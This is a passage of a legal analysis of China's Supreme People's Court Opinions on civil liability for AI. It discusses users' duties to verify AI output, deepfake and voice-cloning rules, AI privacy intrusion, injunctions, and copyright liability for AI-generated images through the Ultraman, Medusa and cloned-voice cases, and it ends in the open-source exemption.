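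The shop manager's case is fairly easy on this standard. Accusing a named private person of a crime can obviously do damage, and he sent the accusation to the people most likely to employ her. He could have asked Lin about it or looked for a court record. If he had instead repeated a chatbot's mistake about which century a local temple was built in, nobody would have a claim against him. For the many cases in between, judges could adapt the factors in Article 1026 of the Civil Code, which concerns news reporting. They include the credibility of the source, the likely damage to reputation, and the ability to verify the content and the cost of doing so. Judges should expect less from a shop manager than from a newspaper.

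Under Liu and Ma's approach, the provider's warnings also increase the user's duty, because users can only foresee errors if they know the system's limits. That seems fair if the warning is informative, but not if a company could shift liability to its customers with a line saying that AI makes mistakes. Liu and Ma therefore want providers to supply clear instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and intended purpose. They also say that putting more of the regulatory burden on users would relieve providers. This could go too far for a user like the manager, who can't see how the chatbot arrived at its answer and is encouraged to trust it when a search app displays false information as fact.

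The EU's AI Act and a Chinese scholars' draft law largely exempt personal, non-professional use. Liu and Ma think that is too generous, because ordinary people cause much of the harm from deepfakes. Pei, for example, is not a professional. Under their proposal, hospitals, courts and large companies that use AI in high-risk ways would also have to appoint trained supervisors, control the input data, monitor the system, and keep logs for at least six months. A user who finds a danger would have to suspend the system and tell the provider. These are proposals for interpreting or improving the law, and judges do not have to adopt them.

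The court has spelled out a duty to check AI output in one setting, litigation. Zhao explains that people who prepare court documents with AI must verify the laws and cases it cites, disclose that they used it and take responsibility for the result. This is a modest demand, because a lawyer can look up a case number in minutes. The duty in litigation doesn't imply that a tourist must check what a chatbot says about a museum.

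### Deepfakes, cloned voices and the dead

Article 4 does not require malice. It is about using AI to imitate a real person, and it sets different conditions for different kinds of imitation:

- **Face or name.** Someone processes another person's name, likeness or similar features with AI without consent, generates a recognisable digital figure, and uses and publishes it.
- **Voice.** Someone uses a person's voice as training material without consent and generates a recognisable imitation of its timbre, intonation and style.
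- **Reputation.** Someone makes a recognisable digital figure or synthetic voice behave improperly or say false things, and this lowers the public's opinion of the person imitated or of anyone else.
- **The dead.** Someone makes or uses a digital figure of a dead person without authorisation and thereby violates that person's name, likeness, reputation or similar interests.

The first two rules are subject to exceptions in other laws. Tsinghua professor Shen Weixing told CCTV News that others may use digital people only with authorisation. An actor's authorisation for a shampoo advertisement would not normally let the agency use his digital double to sell diet pills.

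The rule on faces covers a figure that the defendant both makes and uses. If Pei had made the video and kept it on his own computer, he could argue that Article 4 did not apply. Tang would answer with Article 1019 of the Civil Code, which forbids making, using or publishing a person's likeness without consent. The rule on voices has a different gap. Some programs imitate a voice from a short recording supplied with the request, without further training, so a defendant might argue that the recording was not "training material". A judge should reject this argument because the Civil Code protects voices by reference to the rules on likeness, and the victim suffers the same harm whichever technique the program uses.

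Under the third rule, two people can sue over the same fake. If Pei uses AI to fake Tang accusing her headmaster of stealing school funds, the headmaster can sue over the accusation, and Tang can sue because the fake makes her look like a liar.

When the person harmed is dead, Article 994 of the Civil Code lets the spouse, children and parents sue. Other close relatives can sue only if there is no spouse or child and the parents are dead. The article does not settle disagreements within the family. Suppose a widow orders a talking replica of her husband and their son finds it unbearable. The son will probably lose if she only talks to it at home, because that does little harm to his father's name or reputation. He has a much better case if she rents the replica to a liquor company. The court leaves open whether one relative's permission is enough, and whether the dead man's own wishes would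 override his widow's.

Labelling a video as AI-generated does not make it lawful. Chinese rules already require labels when users upload AI content to a platform, and Liu and Ma want users to label any fake that an ordinary person might mistake for real while scrolling quickly. But they point out that a labelled sexual fake still spreads and hurts its victim. A label mainly helps by telling viewers that a video is fake, and much of the harm to Tang does not depend on viewers believing the video is real.

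### AI searches for private facts

Article 5 applies to people who use AI to uncover someone's private information. Suppose a man gives an AI agent a runner's public posts, which include her route maps, photographs and usual training times, and asks for her home address, which is not public. If he does this to pry into her private life, he infringes her privacy as soon as the agent works out the address, even if he never goes there. Publishing the address or using it to harass her also infringes her privacy.

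The purpose requirement protects many ordinary searches, such as an employer reading an applicant's public work history. The employer would be prying, however, if they asked an AI to infer from the applicant's shopping posts whether she is pregnant. A journalist who traces an official's hidden villa is harder to classify, because the official would say the purpose was to uncover private information and the journalist would say it was to expose corruption. The journalist has the better argument as long as the report sticks to the villa and leaves out the official's children.

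Under the second part of Article 5, using AI to film, watch or listen in on a person's private spaces or activities infringes privacy whatever the user's purpose, unless a law allows it or the person has clearly agreed. A landlord who installs a smart camera in a tenant's bedroom therefore cannot defend himself by saying he only wanted to protect the furniture.

### Court orders that stop the harm

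Tang would rather have the videos stopped than collect damages a year later. Article 8 explains how courts should use the personality rights injunction, a court order against an infringement. Shen notes that the Civil Code already provided for this injunction and that its rules suit AI cases. Infringement takes little effort and spreads quickly, Shen writes, so help often comes too late if the victim must wait for a lawsuit to end.

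Tang must produce evidence that someone is violating her personality rights or is about to, and that she will suffer harm that is difficult to repair unless the court acts promptly. 刘 reports that Si Yanli, the deputy head of the court's research office, gave almost exactly this example, a victim whose face appears in fabricated sexual material. A false claim about a prison sentence that circulates while Lin is looking for work might also qualify. A chatbot's error about her year of graduation would not, since a later correction would repair any harm.

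The court can order Pei to stop making and sending the videos. It can also order the website that hosts them, or the AI provider whose app made them, to take necessary measures. Tang does not have to prove fault, so she could also obtain an order against people who shared a video believing it was real. Shen points out that the order must not go further than necessary. A judge could require the provider to block sexual images of Tang but should not normally shut down its whole video service.

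Tang can write a notice herself in an hour, and the provider decides whether she is right. If it wrongly refuses, she can claim damages for the additional harm, but nothing forces it to act that day. An injunction takes longer to obtain because a judge must grant it, and Tang must prove urgency. Once granted, it is binding, and a person who disobeys it risks a fine or detention under the Civil Procedure Law. A judge can also grant an injunction before anything is published. If Pei writes "tomorrow everyone at your school will see this", a website has nothing to delete yet, but Tang can already show the judge that an infringement is about to happen.

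Tang can use both routes, and she would do well to send the notices first and apply to the court the same day. An injunction won't pay for her lost tutoring fees, so she still needs an ordinary claim for those. Judges will also have to watch for abuse. A businessman could apply for an order against an accurate investigation by calling it an AI fabrication, and a judge who has heard only his side may find it hard to tell whether that is true.

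### Businesses that use AI on their customers

A business can be the user too, and the Opinions address two business practices. The first is using an algorithm to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms for the same goods or services. The business is liable if this violates someone's rights and causes loss. Rules from 2022 already forbid unreasonable price differences that algorithms base on customers' preferences and buying habits, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026) of the law firm Han Kun.

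Liability for charging customers different prices depends mostly on whether the difference is "unreasonable." Suppose a travel app offers the same hotel room at the same time for 400 yuan to one customer and 460 to another. The difference is easy to defend if the first customer used a coupon openly offered to newcomers, but hard to defend if the algorithm charged the second customer more because it had learned that she never compares prices. In that case, she can also invoke the Personal Information Protection Law, with its presumption of fault, because the app used her personal data to set the price.

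However, her loss is only 60 yuan, and few people would hire a lawyer and sue over that. If the app overcharges a million customers by the same amount, it gains 60 million yuan. The same statute allows prosecutors or consumer organisations to bring public-interest lawsuits, which are a more realistic remedy than individual claims.

In the other practice, a seller uses AI to imitate a celebrity in an advertisement. If this amounts to fraud, consumers can claim punitive damages, meaning money beyond their actual loss. Article 55 of the Consumer Protection Law sets these at three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. A customer who paid 300 yuan for a face cream because an AI imitation of a famous actress praised it could return the cream, get her 300 yuan back and receive 900 more. If the cream cost 99 yuan, she would receive the minimum of 500 yuan, because three times the price is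 only 297.

A seller owes punitive damages for fraud only if it meant to deceive and the fake endorsement misled the customer into buying. If its advertising agency showed it a convincing forged contract with the actress, the seller may have been careless but not fraudulent. It would then owe no punitive damages, though the actress could still sue it for using her face. A customer who knew the endorsement was fake and bought the cream anyway was not misled, so could not claim punitive damages.

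The court expects these customers to do little checking of their own. Zhou Jiahai, the head of its research office, said the law has to intervene because not every consumer can become an expert at spotting deception, Xinhua reports. This is consistent with the duty to check described above. Unlike the manager, who put someone else at risk by forwarding the story about Lin, the woman who bought the cream risked only her own money and had no reason to investigate on the seller's behalf.

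## Copyright infringement by AI output

In Article 12 of the Opinions, the court gave judges a separate rule for copyright claims, which an illustrator has to rely on when their drawing appears in AI output. An actress can sue over her likeness if an advertisement uses her face without her consent.

Suppose Ms Qiao publishes a children's book about a fox in a diving helmet. Mr Dai, who owns a copy, asks an AI drawing app to draw the fox and prints the picture on mugs. Everyone involved has an excuse. The laboratory that trained the model never saw Dai's request, the company that runs the app did not know about the fox, and Dai did not draw the picture.

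### How the court divides responsibility

Under Article 12, judges consider a list of factors before deciding what the developer, the provider and the user are each liable for, according to 刘新源 (2026), in *以人为本智能向善*, another article from the court system's newspaper. The list is open-ended and includes the type of AI service, the characteristics of the industry, the source of the training data, how far each party took part, the necessary measures they took and how much they earned.

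Meng reports that Li Jian, the head of the intellectual property division, explained the principle behind the list as follows: AI generation is no excuse, and each party's responsibility must match its control and its duty of care. Control means what a party could have prevented, and duty of care means what the law expects it to do with that control. The app company can't retrain a model it only rents, but a judge can expect it to block requests for Qiao's fox once it knows about her book.

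程 reads the principle to mean that a platform can no longer escape all liability by claiming to be a mere tool, but isn't liable for everything its AI does. 安 (2026) reports in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* that Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sees a system of tiered liability along the industry's supply chain. That reading seems too generous, because the court gave judges one list for all three roles and assigned no role a fixed share. Any tiers will have to come from later judgments.

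Most of the factors resemble those in Article 3, but the source of the training data matters especially in copyright. Li Jian framed the question as who "fed" the data to the AI. Dai supplied the data if he uploaded twenty pages of the book so that the app could learn to draw the fox, but the laboratory supplied it if it had already trained its model on the book and the model could draw the fox before Dai used the app. In 上海证券报's *训练数据来源是判定AI侵权重要标尺* (2026), Li Zonghui, a professor at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, calls the source of the data an important yardstick for judging infringement.

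Profit is a less reliable guide. A company that charges extra for pictures of a famous character has a reason to tolerate copying, and the judge can fairly count that against it. A flat monthly fee is much weaker evidence, because the company earns the same whether Dai asks for Qiao's fox or a sunset.

Li Jian gave a more definite test for users. A user infringes if he knew or should have known of the earlier work, used AI to make something substantially similar, and has no defence such as fair use. Dai infringes under this test because he owns the book and so knew or should have known of Qiao's picture. Suppose a café owner, Ms Fu, has never seen the book. She asks the same app for "a fox exploring the sea", gets almost exactly Qiao's picture and prints it on her menus. Copyright protects the way Qiao drew her fox, though not the idea of a fox under water, so the picture on the menus is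 still substantially similar. Fu would probably have to stop using it once Qiao told her, but on ordinary principles of fault she would owe no compensation, because she had no reason to know of Qiao's work.

Article 12 also covers unfair competition. Li Jian's examples include businesses that use AI-generated pictures, videos and virtual people to fabricate traffic and good reviews, or that use fake popular-science videos with swapped faces to advertise a product.

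### Direct and contributory infringement

Judges must decide who infringed Qiao's copyright and who only helped before they can divide liability. **Direct infringement** means doing something the law reserves for the rights holder, without permission or a legal exception. The most relevant acts here are reproducing a work, adapting it, and making it available online. **Contributory infringement** means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe directly.

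Qiao can get a court order to stop a direct infringer without proving fault, but she normally has to prove fault to get compensation. To hold a contributor liable, she must prove that someone else infringed directly, and that the contributor knew or should have known about it and still helped or failed to act. The contributor is then jointly and severally liable with the direct infringer.

A copy shop shows why AI is hard to classify. If a clerk copies a novel for a customer, the shop makes the copy, but if the customer uses a self-service machine, the customer makes it and the shop has at most helped. A drawing app runs automatically, like the machine, but Fu didn't bring anything to copy, since she only typed a few words and the app supplied the fox.

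### The Ultraman cases

Two courts classified AI providers differently in cases about Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. Shanghai Xinchuanghua, a company with rights to the character in China, brought both cases.

In the Guangzhou case, the defendant ran a website that offered AI chat and AI drawing. According to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, a prompt containing the word "Ultraman" produced pictures of the character. The defendant had not trained the model and used another company's system through a programming interface. The plaintiff, Xinchuanghua, complained that the website sold memberships and drawing credits, and asked for 300,000 yuan.

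On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held the website's operator liable for direct infringement because it had reproduced and adapted the Ultraman works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *China Trends and Developments* that the court reasoned that the system had generated the pictures autonomously in response to what users typed. The court ordered the operator to stop and to pay 10,000 yuan, but did not order it to delete Ultraman from any training data, because the operator had not done the training. Ma (2025) points out in an earlier *China Trends and Developments* that neither the users nor the model's developer took part in the case, and that either might have been liable too.

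*China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as possibly a strict liability standard, because the court found infringement without asking what the operator knew or could have prevented. That label is a little too strong because, as the paper also notes, the court considered fault when it set the damages. The operator had no proper complaint channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not clearly label the pictures as AI-generated. The court therefore treated the operator as judges ordinarily treat a direct infringer.

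Another criticism, made by Jiang and Wu in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, is that the court should first have decided whether copyright could protect the AI's pictures. This seems unnecessary for reproduction, since a photocopy infringes even though nobody owns a new copyright in it. The criticism is stronger for adaptation, which Chinese law defines as changing a work to create a new original work. A court that finds an adaptation has therefore arguably assumed that AI output can be original.

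In the Hangzhou case, by contrast, the platform's users uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained LoRA models on them. A LoRA model is a small add-on that adapts an existing image model to produce a particular character or style, and training one takes far fewer pictures than training the original model. Users could then generate as many Ultraman pictures as they liked. The platform supplied the tools, but nobody showed that it had trained its own base model on Ultraman.

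The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had not directly infringed copyright. The users' commands determined what the AI generated and who would see it, and the platform had not uploaded the original pictures or published the results. The court also found no evidence that the platform had conspired with its users.

It then considered contributory infringement. The court accepted that a provider cannot fully control what users enter or what its model generates, and has no general duty to screen everything in advance. To decide whether this provider was at fault, it looked at:

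- the nature of the service;
- how famous the work was and how obvious the infringement;
- how widely the AI could spread infringing content;
- the provider's business model and profit incentives;
- whether it had taken reasonable precautions.

The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court decided the Ultraman appeal on 30 December 2024. Ultraman is a highly recognisable cartoon character, and the court held that the platform should have known about its users' infringing add-ons and had not taken reasonable care. The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan, including expenses.

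The trial court also refused Xinchuanghua's request that the platform delete all Ultraman content, because users might keep such pictures for private study or enjoyment, and licensed users might be entitled to them. That limit is sensible, though a crude filter on the word "Ultraman" would block those uses too.

The provider that only contributed to the infringement had to pay three times as much as the direct infringer. If nobody can establish the loss, the infringer's profit or a reasonable licence fee, judges may choose a sum between 500 yuan and 5 million yuan, so the seriousness of the conduct can matter more than whether the infringement was direct or contributory. Both awards are close to the bottom of that range, and paying 30,000 yuan could have little effect on a large platform.

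### The Medusa case

In the third case, which concerned Medusa, a character in the fantasy series *Fights Break Sphere*, the user was among those sued. On 3 November 2025 the Shanghai Jinshan District People's Court held the user liable for direct infringement and cleared the platform. Li and colleagues report that the platform had met its duty of care by setting up a complaint mechanism and including intellectual property clauses in its user agreements, and that there was no evidence of fault. The court had not published its judgment when they wrote, and they do not say how much the user had to pay, whether the user had trained an add-on, or how the platform made money.

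| | Guangzhou, Ultraman | Hangzhou, Ultraman | Shanghai, Medusa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Another company's model; the defendant trained nothing | Users uploaded pictures and trained add-ons | Not reported |
| Prompts | Website users | Platform users | The user held liable |
| What the provider knew | Considered only for damages | Should have known of the infringing add-ons | No evidence of fault |
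| Provider's earnings | Memberships and drawing credits, according to the claimant | Court weighed profit incentives; no figure reported | Not reported |
| Provider's precautions | No proper complaint channel or warning | Not effective | Complaint channel and contract clauses |
| Who was liable | Provider, directly | Provider, as a contributor | User, directly |
| Sum | 10,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan | Not reported |

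### The new factors applied to the three cases

Article 12 supports the Hangzhou result best. The users supplied the training pictures, which made them the main infringers, while the platform provided the tools, had a commercial interest and took too few precautions. The court's 2024 list of factors closely resembles the one in Article 12. Article 12 does not mention the fame of the work, but judges can still consider it, since fame is often the best evidence of what a platform should have known.

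The Guangzhou operator would probably lose again, because users supplied only a word and the service supplied the picture. The operator also charged for the service, could have filtered prompts and pictures, and lacked basic precautions. After finding infringement, a judge following Li Jian would have to go further than the Guangzhou court did and relate the operator's liability to what it could control. The judge would also have to consider the developer that trained the model. If the developer had used thousands of pictures of Ultraman, its share of the liability might well be larger than the operator's. Article 12 gives the judge a reason to look at the developer but no formula for dividing the 10,000 yuan between the two companies.

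The finding against the user in the Medusa case fits the test for users if the user recognised Medusa, which seems likely. The decision to clear the platform is harder to assess. Regulators already require every generative AI provider to have a complaint channel, and a contract clause against infringement is easy to write. If those two steps were always enough, almost every established company could escape liability under the factor about necessary measures. The steps seem adequate for a general drawing tool whose staff had no sign that anybody was copying Medusa. If the platform had promoted a Medusa add-on on its home page and taken a fee for each use, the reasoning from Hangzhou would support holding it liable.

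Fame could also explain some of the difference. A platform's employees should recognise Ultraman, but they may not follow fantasy series, and they will certainly not recognise Qiao's fox. Her most practical step is to send the app company a notice with pages from her book and the infringing pictures. Although Article 7 does not cover copyright, a company that ignores such a notice knows what its users are doing and would find it hard to deny fault. Xiong Qi, who would apply the rules for hosting services to AI platforms, also wants providers that receive a valid notice to label the parts of the output that come from someone else's work. A label could lead Fu to Qiao, who might sell her a licence, though it would not undo the copying.

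Neither the three cases nor Article 12 settles whether a platform directly infringes copyright when its system produces details that nobody chose. Li and colleagues conclude from the cases that a platform is generally not a direct infringer unless it provides infringing training data, directly controls the generation or colludes with users. For Fu's menu, much depends on what "controls" means. Fu did not choose the drawing style, the helmet or the pose. Nobody at the app company chose them either, but its system produced them. A judge could reasonably call the company a direct infringer that was not at fault, or say that nobody at the company infringed. Under the first view, Qiao at least gets an order to stop without having to argue about negligence.

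### Training on copyrighted works

The court deliberately left open whether training AI on copyrighted works without permission is infringement, and whether copyright protects AI output. Li Jian said the disagreement during drafting was too great.

安 reports the arguments about training from the drafters' commentary on the Opinions. Supporters of treating it as fair use, or as no infringement at all, made these points:

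- Training resembles human learning, does not interfere with the normal use of a work and usually does not reproduce it.
- A model needs an enormous number of works with scattered owners, so asking each of them for permission would cost too much and hold back AI.

Opponents replied that a model can sometimes reproduce a work it was trained on or generate content that competes with it. They also argued that training varies too much for a single rule, since a university's research project is different from a commercial product, and that the existing rules on fair use do not cover training.

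The last reply is the strongest legally. The Copyright Law lists the permitted uses, and its catch-all clause adds only those provided for by "laws and administrative regulations". As Ran and colleagues point out, training a commercial model is not on the list. American judges have more freedom because they weigh general factors set out in their statute. In June 2025, judges in California ruled that certain uses of works for training were fair. The Supreme People's Court cannot add to China's list by issuing an opinion. This may explain its silence better than the disagreement among experts does.

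Some Chinese scholars try to avoid the list by arguing that training turns a text into fragments for statistical analysis and does not use its expression, so copyright does not apply. This is plausible for a model that learns from Qiao's book that foxes have pointed ears, but much less so for one that redraws her fox on request. Others argue that loading a work into temporary memory is not legally reproduction. But developers normally keep their training data on disks, and the lawyers 叶志豪, 赵宇先 and 陆利锋 (2026) think in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* that loading, analysing and storing works on servers may very well infringe the reproduction right.

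No Chinese court seems to have decided whether training AI on copyrighted works is lawful. Li and colleagues list conditional fair use for training among the principles that courts have developed, but the results of the three cases don't clearly show it. The Hangzhou judges, for example, had no evidence that the platform had trained on such works, so they didn't need to decide whether doing so would have been lawful. A better test may be the lawsuit that the streaming company iQIYI filed against the AI company MiniMax in Shanghai in January 2025, which covers both training and output and asks for about 100,000 yuan.

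### Copyright in AI output

Courts have at least taken positions on the other open question. In February 2023, a man named Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a girl at dusk. He chose the model, wrote prompts for what he did and did not want, and adjusted the settings. A blogger named Liu then cut off Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article. In *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), 北京互联网法院 explains that it protected the picture as Li's work because he had put thought into it from conception to final selection and it reflected his own aesthetic choices.

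Courts later became stricter. In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim because the claimant had not kept full records of how they generated the content. Two months later, the Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court treated unstructured, list-like prompts as ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

The drafters did not choose between these approaches. According to 安, they write in their commentary that a protected work must be an original human creation with a certain form of expression, and that experts strongly disagree on whether AI output qualifies. They add that no precedent in the world provides for copyright in AI-generated content. That is at least debatable, since British law has treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author since 1988.

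曹 (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, argues that protecting AI output by copyright would distort the incentive to create and reduce what everyone may freely use. For example, a company could generate a million pictures of foxes and then threaten to sue illustrators who draw foxes. 曹 would protect only collections of AI output that a person has selected and arranged, with a statutory licence that lets others use them. 曹 would also compensate the creators whose works train the models.

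Whether a user counts as the author of an AI picture also affects who is liable for it. 张金平 (2025) warns in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护* that protecting AI pictures like photographs may shift direct infringement from whoever executes an idea to whoever conceives it. If Dai's prompts make him the author of the fox picture, it is natural to treat him as its infringer too, with the app company only a helper, as in Hangzhou. If the picture has no human author, the company that generated it looks more like the infringer, as in Guangzhou.

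张金平 objects that a camera mechanically records what the photographer sees, whereas an AI transforms a request in its own way. He would give copyright to a user who had visualised the picture, kept reasonable control over how the AI carried out the idea and recorded the process. This test also works fairly well for liability. A user who uploads pictures of Ultraman and refines the result twenty times controls the copying, and Fu does not. But a person can infringe without being an author, for example by photocopying a novel, so a judge can hold Dai liable without deciding whether he owns a copyright in his mugs.

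### How the training question affects liability for output

A judge can decide a case about output without ruling on whether the training was lawful, as the courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou did. But Article 12 makes the source of the training data a factor, and its weight depends on whether training without permission is lawful. If it is unlawful, the use of unlicensed data counts heavily against the developer, whereas if it is lawful, that use shows only that the developer should have foreseen copies in the output and guarded against them.

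Suppose Qiao lost a licensing deal with a restaurant chain because of Fu's menus, and the deal would have paid her 30,000 yuan. Fu had no reason to know of the book. The app company took ordinary precautions and blocked the fox as soon as Qiao complained. The laboratory had trained its model on a scanned copy of the book without asking her.

If that training was an infringement, Qiao has a good claim against the laboratory for the whole 30,000 yuan, because copying the book was unlawful and a near-copy of the fox was a foreseeable result. She could have sued before anyone generated a picture. If the training was lawful, she has to identify some other mistake by the laboratory. It might have left hundreds of duplicates of one drawing in its data, which makes a model more likely to memorise that drawing, or failed to test whether the model reproduced its training pictures. If the laboratory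 made no such mistake, Qiao bears the loss.

Whether the training was lawful also matters when the user is at fault. Suppose Dai's mugs cause another 30,000 yuan of loss and the judge finds that he and the laboratory acted separately. If the training was unlawful, the judge might hold Dai 70 per cent responsible and the laboratory 30 per cent, so that Dai owes 21,000 yuan. If the training was lawful and the laboratory was careful, Dai owes all 30,000 yuan, even though the evidence about him is the same.

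Whether unlicensed training is lawful also matters to the app company. The Interim Measures require providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, as 新民周刊 notes. If unlicensed training is unlawful, Qiao can argue that the company was at fault for renting a model trained that way, whatever it did after her complaint. The company could respond that it had no way to check the laboratory's data. A developer that denies infringement in litigation has to produce its training records, but the app company may not have seen them when it signed the contract.

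Judges could avoid some of this uncertainty by treating the source of the data only as evidence of what each party could foresee and control, without ruling on whether the training was lawful. That would fit Li Jian's principle and let them decide current cases. But if the legislature or a later court decides that training requires permission, this approach would have set the developer's liability too low.

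The Supreme People's Court notes that the national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for rules on who owns AI output and on the responsibilities of developers, operators and users. But by early December 2026, the court did not appear to have published any of its planned reference cases on the open questions. The most relevant new document was a draft of twelve measures that the National Data Administration, a government agency, released for comment on 26 November. Xinhua reports that the draft promotes the lawful use of data for training and encourages companies to pay for data.

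The draft also forbids AI companies from infringing copyright in their output and requires them to take reasonable and necessary measures. A company that has followed the law and taken such measures could use this as a factual basis for reducing or removing its liability, according to 第一财经's *国家数据局征求意见* (2026). This is close to the reasoning that cleared the platform in the Medusa case. If the agency adopts the draft, it will not bind judges the way a statute does, but the app company in Qiao's case would cite it. Qiao would answer that encouraging companies to pay for data does not settle whether the laboratory was allowed to scan her book for free.

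## Model developers, open-source contributors and other upstream suppliers

The laboratory that trained its model on Ms Qiao's book never dealt with her or with the people who copied her fox. It is an upstream supplier, a business whose work reaches the public through other companies. Most AI services depend on several such suppliers, and a victim may not know their names.

Suppose Mr Su applies to rent a flat, and the landlord looks him up in an app for checking tenants. The app states that a court once evicted Su for unpaid rent, but the court evicted a different man with the same name. Su loses the flat and has to take a dearer one, which costs him an extra 80,000 yuan. Five parties had a hand in this:

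- The **data supplier** collected published court judgments, merged the records of the two men and sold the collection.
- The **model developer** trained a general language model, which contained nothing about Su.
- The **adapting company** fine-tuned that model, meaning that it trained the model further, using the supplier's records so that it could answer questions about tenants.
- The **service provider** runs the app.
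- The **user** is the landlord.

Under Article 2 of the Opinions, the adapting company is presumably a developer, while the data supplier has to come under "and others". Real supply chains can be more complicated than this one. In *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究*, 傅宏宇, 贾开 and 彭靖芷 (2026) count seven main types of participant in open-source AI alone and describe them as a network. However a judge classifies the companies, the data supplier's conduct needs the closest scrutiny, because Su's trouble began with the merged records. The adapting company and the provider could have checked for namesakes, but the developer of the general model could have done very little to prevent the error.

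### General, specialised, open and closed models

In Article 2, the Supreme People's Court tells judges to distinguish general from specialised models, and open-source from closed-source ones. Judges should consider how the models work, how their risks spread and who can control them, and then divide liability reasonably. The court sets no presumption for any type of model, so a judge cannot excuse a developer merely because its model is general or open.

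Developers of general models cannot foresee every use, whereas the adapting company in Su's case knew that landlords would use its specialised model to judge people, and could have tested it on a few hundred common names before selling it. But a flaw in a general model spreads to every product that other companies build on it. If the laboratory's model tended to confuse people who share a name, it could harm tenants, job applicants and patients in a thousand apps, and only the laboratory could fix the flaw in all of them at once. The developer of a general model therefore has a better excuse for an isolated error than for a flaw that many of its customers have reported.

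A company that offers a closed model keeps it on its own servers and answers requests from outside, so it can watch for abuse, block an output or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The developer cannot block what other people do with their copies or take the copies back.

This lack of control is a good reason for leniency about what happens after the release. It is also a reason to expect more care *before* the release, because the developer fully controls the decision to release and cannot reverse it. 傅宏宇 and colleagues argue that open-source AI has not created additional ("incremental") risk. That is plausible for false stories about tenants, which closed models also produce, but less so for software that makes sexual fakes of real people, if closed services block them.

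### Five companies and one cloned voice

In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court had to divide fault along a supply chain in what Xinhua calls the country's first AI-generated voice infringement case. A voice actor named Yin had found a synthetic version of their voice in works on several apps. Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. The media company gave them to a software company with permission to use and modify them, including commercially. The software company built a text-to-speech voice from one of the recordings, the voice reached the public through other companies, and Yin sued all five companies involved.

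| Defendant | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | Supplied the recordings | Liable with the software company for 250,000 yuan |
| Software company | Built and sold the synthetic voice | Liable with the media company for the 250,000 yuan; apology |
| Cloud company | Ran the platform on which the software company sold the voice | No compensation |
| Reseller | Ordered the voice for the app company | No compensation |
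| App company | Offered the voice to the public through a programming interface | Apology, but no compensation |

The court held that a person's rights in their voice extend to an AI voice if listeners can recognise the person from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. Copyright in a recording allows a company to sell copies, but not to let someone else make an AI version of the speaker's voice. The media company therefore had no power to give the software company permission, and both were liable for using Yin's voice without consent.

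The court found the other three not at fault. They had taken no part in the recording or the training, and the app company had used the finished voice unaltered. The app company still had to apologise, presumably because its product infringed Yin's rights even though the company had not been careless.

The Opinions would probably not change most of this result. The rule on voices in Article 4 describes exactly what the software company did. It does not mention companies that only supply recordings, so a judge would have to rely on the ordinary rules on fault to hold the media company liable. That should be easy, because the media company knew what the software company might do with the recordings and could have asked Yin, whom it had hired.

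The app company's position is less secure today. Buyers of synthetic voices can now read in a published court document that cloning a voice requires consent. A company can request the speaker's signed agreement from the seller in one email, so a judge could well find it careless if it never asked. If the seller produced a convincing forgery, the app company should still win. The app company would also have to act on a notice from Yin under Article 7.

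Judges in other cities do not have to follow the Beijing judgment. The AI cases that the Beijing court has published as models are not binding precedents and may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court has also selected them, according to an article in National Law Review.

### The open-source rule

The software company in Yin's case sold its product. The Supreme People's Court has a more lenient rule for those who give their work away, in the intellectual property section of the Opinions. The lawyer You Yunting (2026) quotes the rule in full in *最高院出台新规*.

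In the first of the rule's two parts, the court tells judges to give open-source developers and providers "appropriate" exemption from liability, based on factors that include the type of open-source licence, its specific restrictions, the measures taken for safety and legal compliance, and the extent of disclosure. Some licences allow almost any use of the software, while others forbid uses such as making sexual fakes. A judge should not give much credit for a ban that the developer has no means of enforcing, since it takes no effort to write.

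In the second part, a judge *may* find the developer or provider not liable at all if:

1. it supplied the software free of charge and as open source;
2. it supplied some of the code modules needed to develop AI software;
3. it publicly explained what the modules do and their safety risks; and
4. the infringement resulted from someone else's use of them.

According to 安, the drafters wrote in their commentary that people who release software for free should owe less care than those who supply open-source software commercially, because they do not profit from licensing it and generally cannot control how others use it. Tsinghua professor Shen Weixing gave CCTV News much the same explanation.

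*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) rejects special treatment of this kind, comparing it to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits by people they injured. In Choi's view, the ordinary reasons for requiring care still apply to donated code, even if the donation is generous and useful. This argument works well against the drafters' point about profit, because a free module can do as much damage as an expensive one, but it is weaker against their point about control. However, a contributor who could neither foresee nor prevent the harm is not at fault and would win under Article 1165 of the Civil Code without any exemption, so the exemption changes the result only for contributors who were careless.

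*人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), an article on product liability for AI, similarly concluded that the law did not need a separate open-source defence. The best argument for one is that even an innocent volunteer who is sued has to pay a lawyer, and a clear rule may prevent the lawsuit or end it early.

### Testing the exemption

The rule covers a volunteer who publishes a free face-recognition module, explains how it works and warns that it often confuses siblings. If a company builds the module into a payment app without further checks and a man uses the app to empty his brother's account, the judge may excuse the volunteer, and the brother would then have to sue the company.

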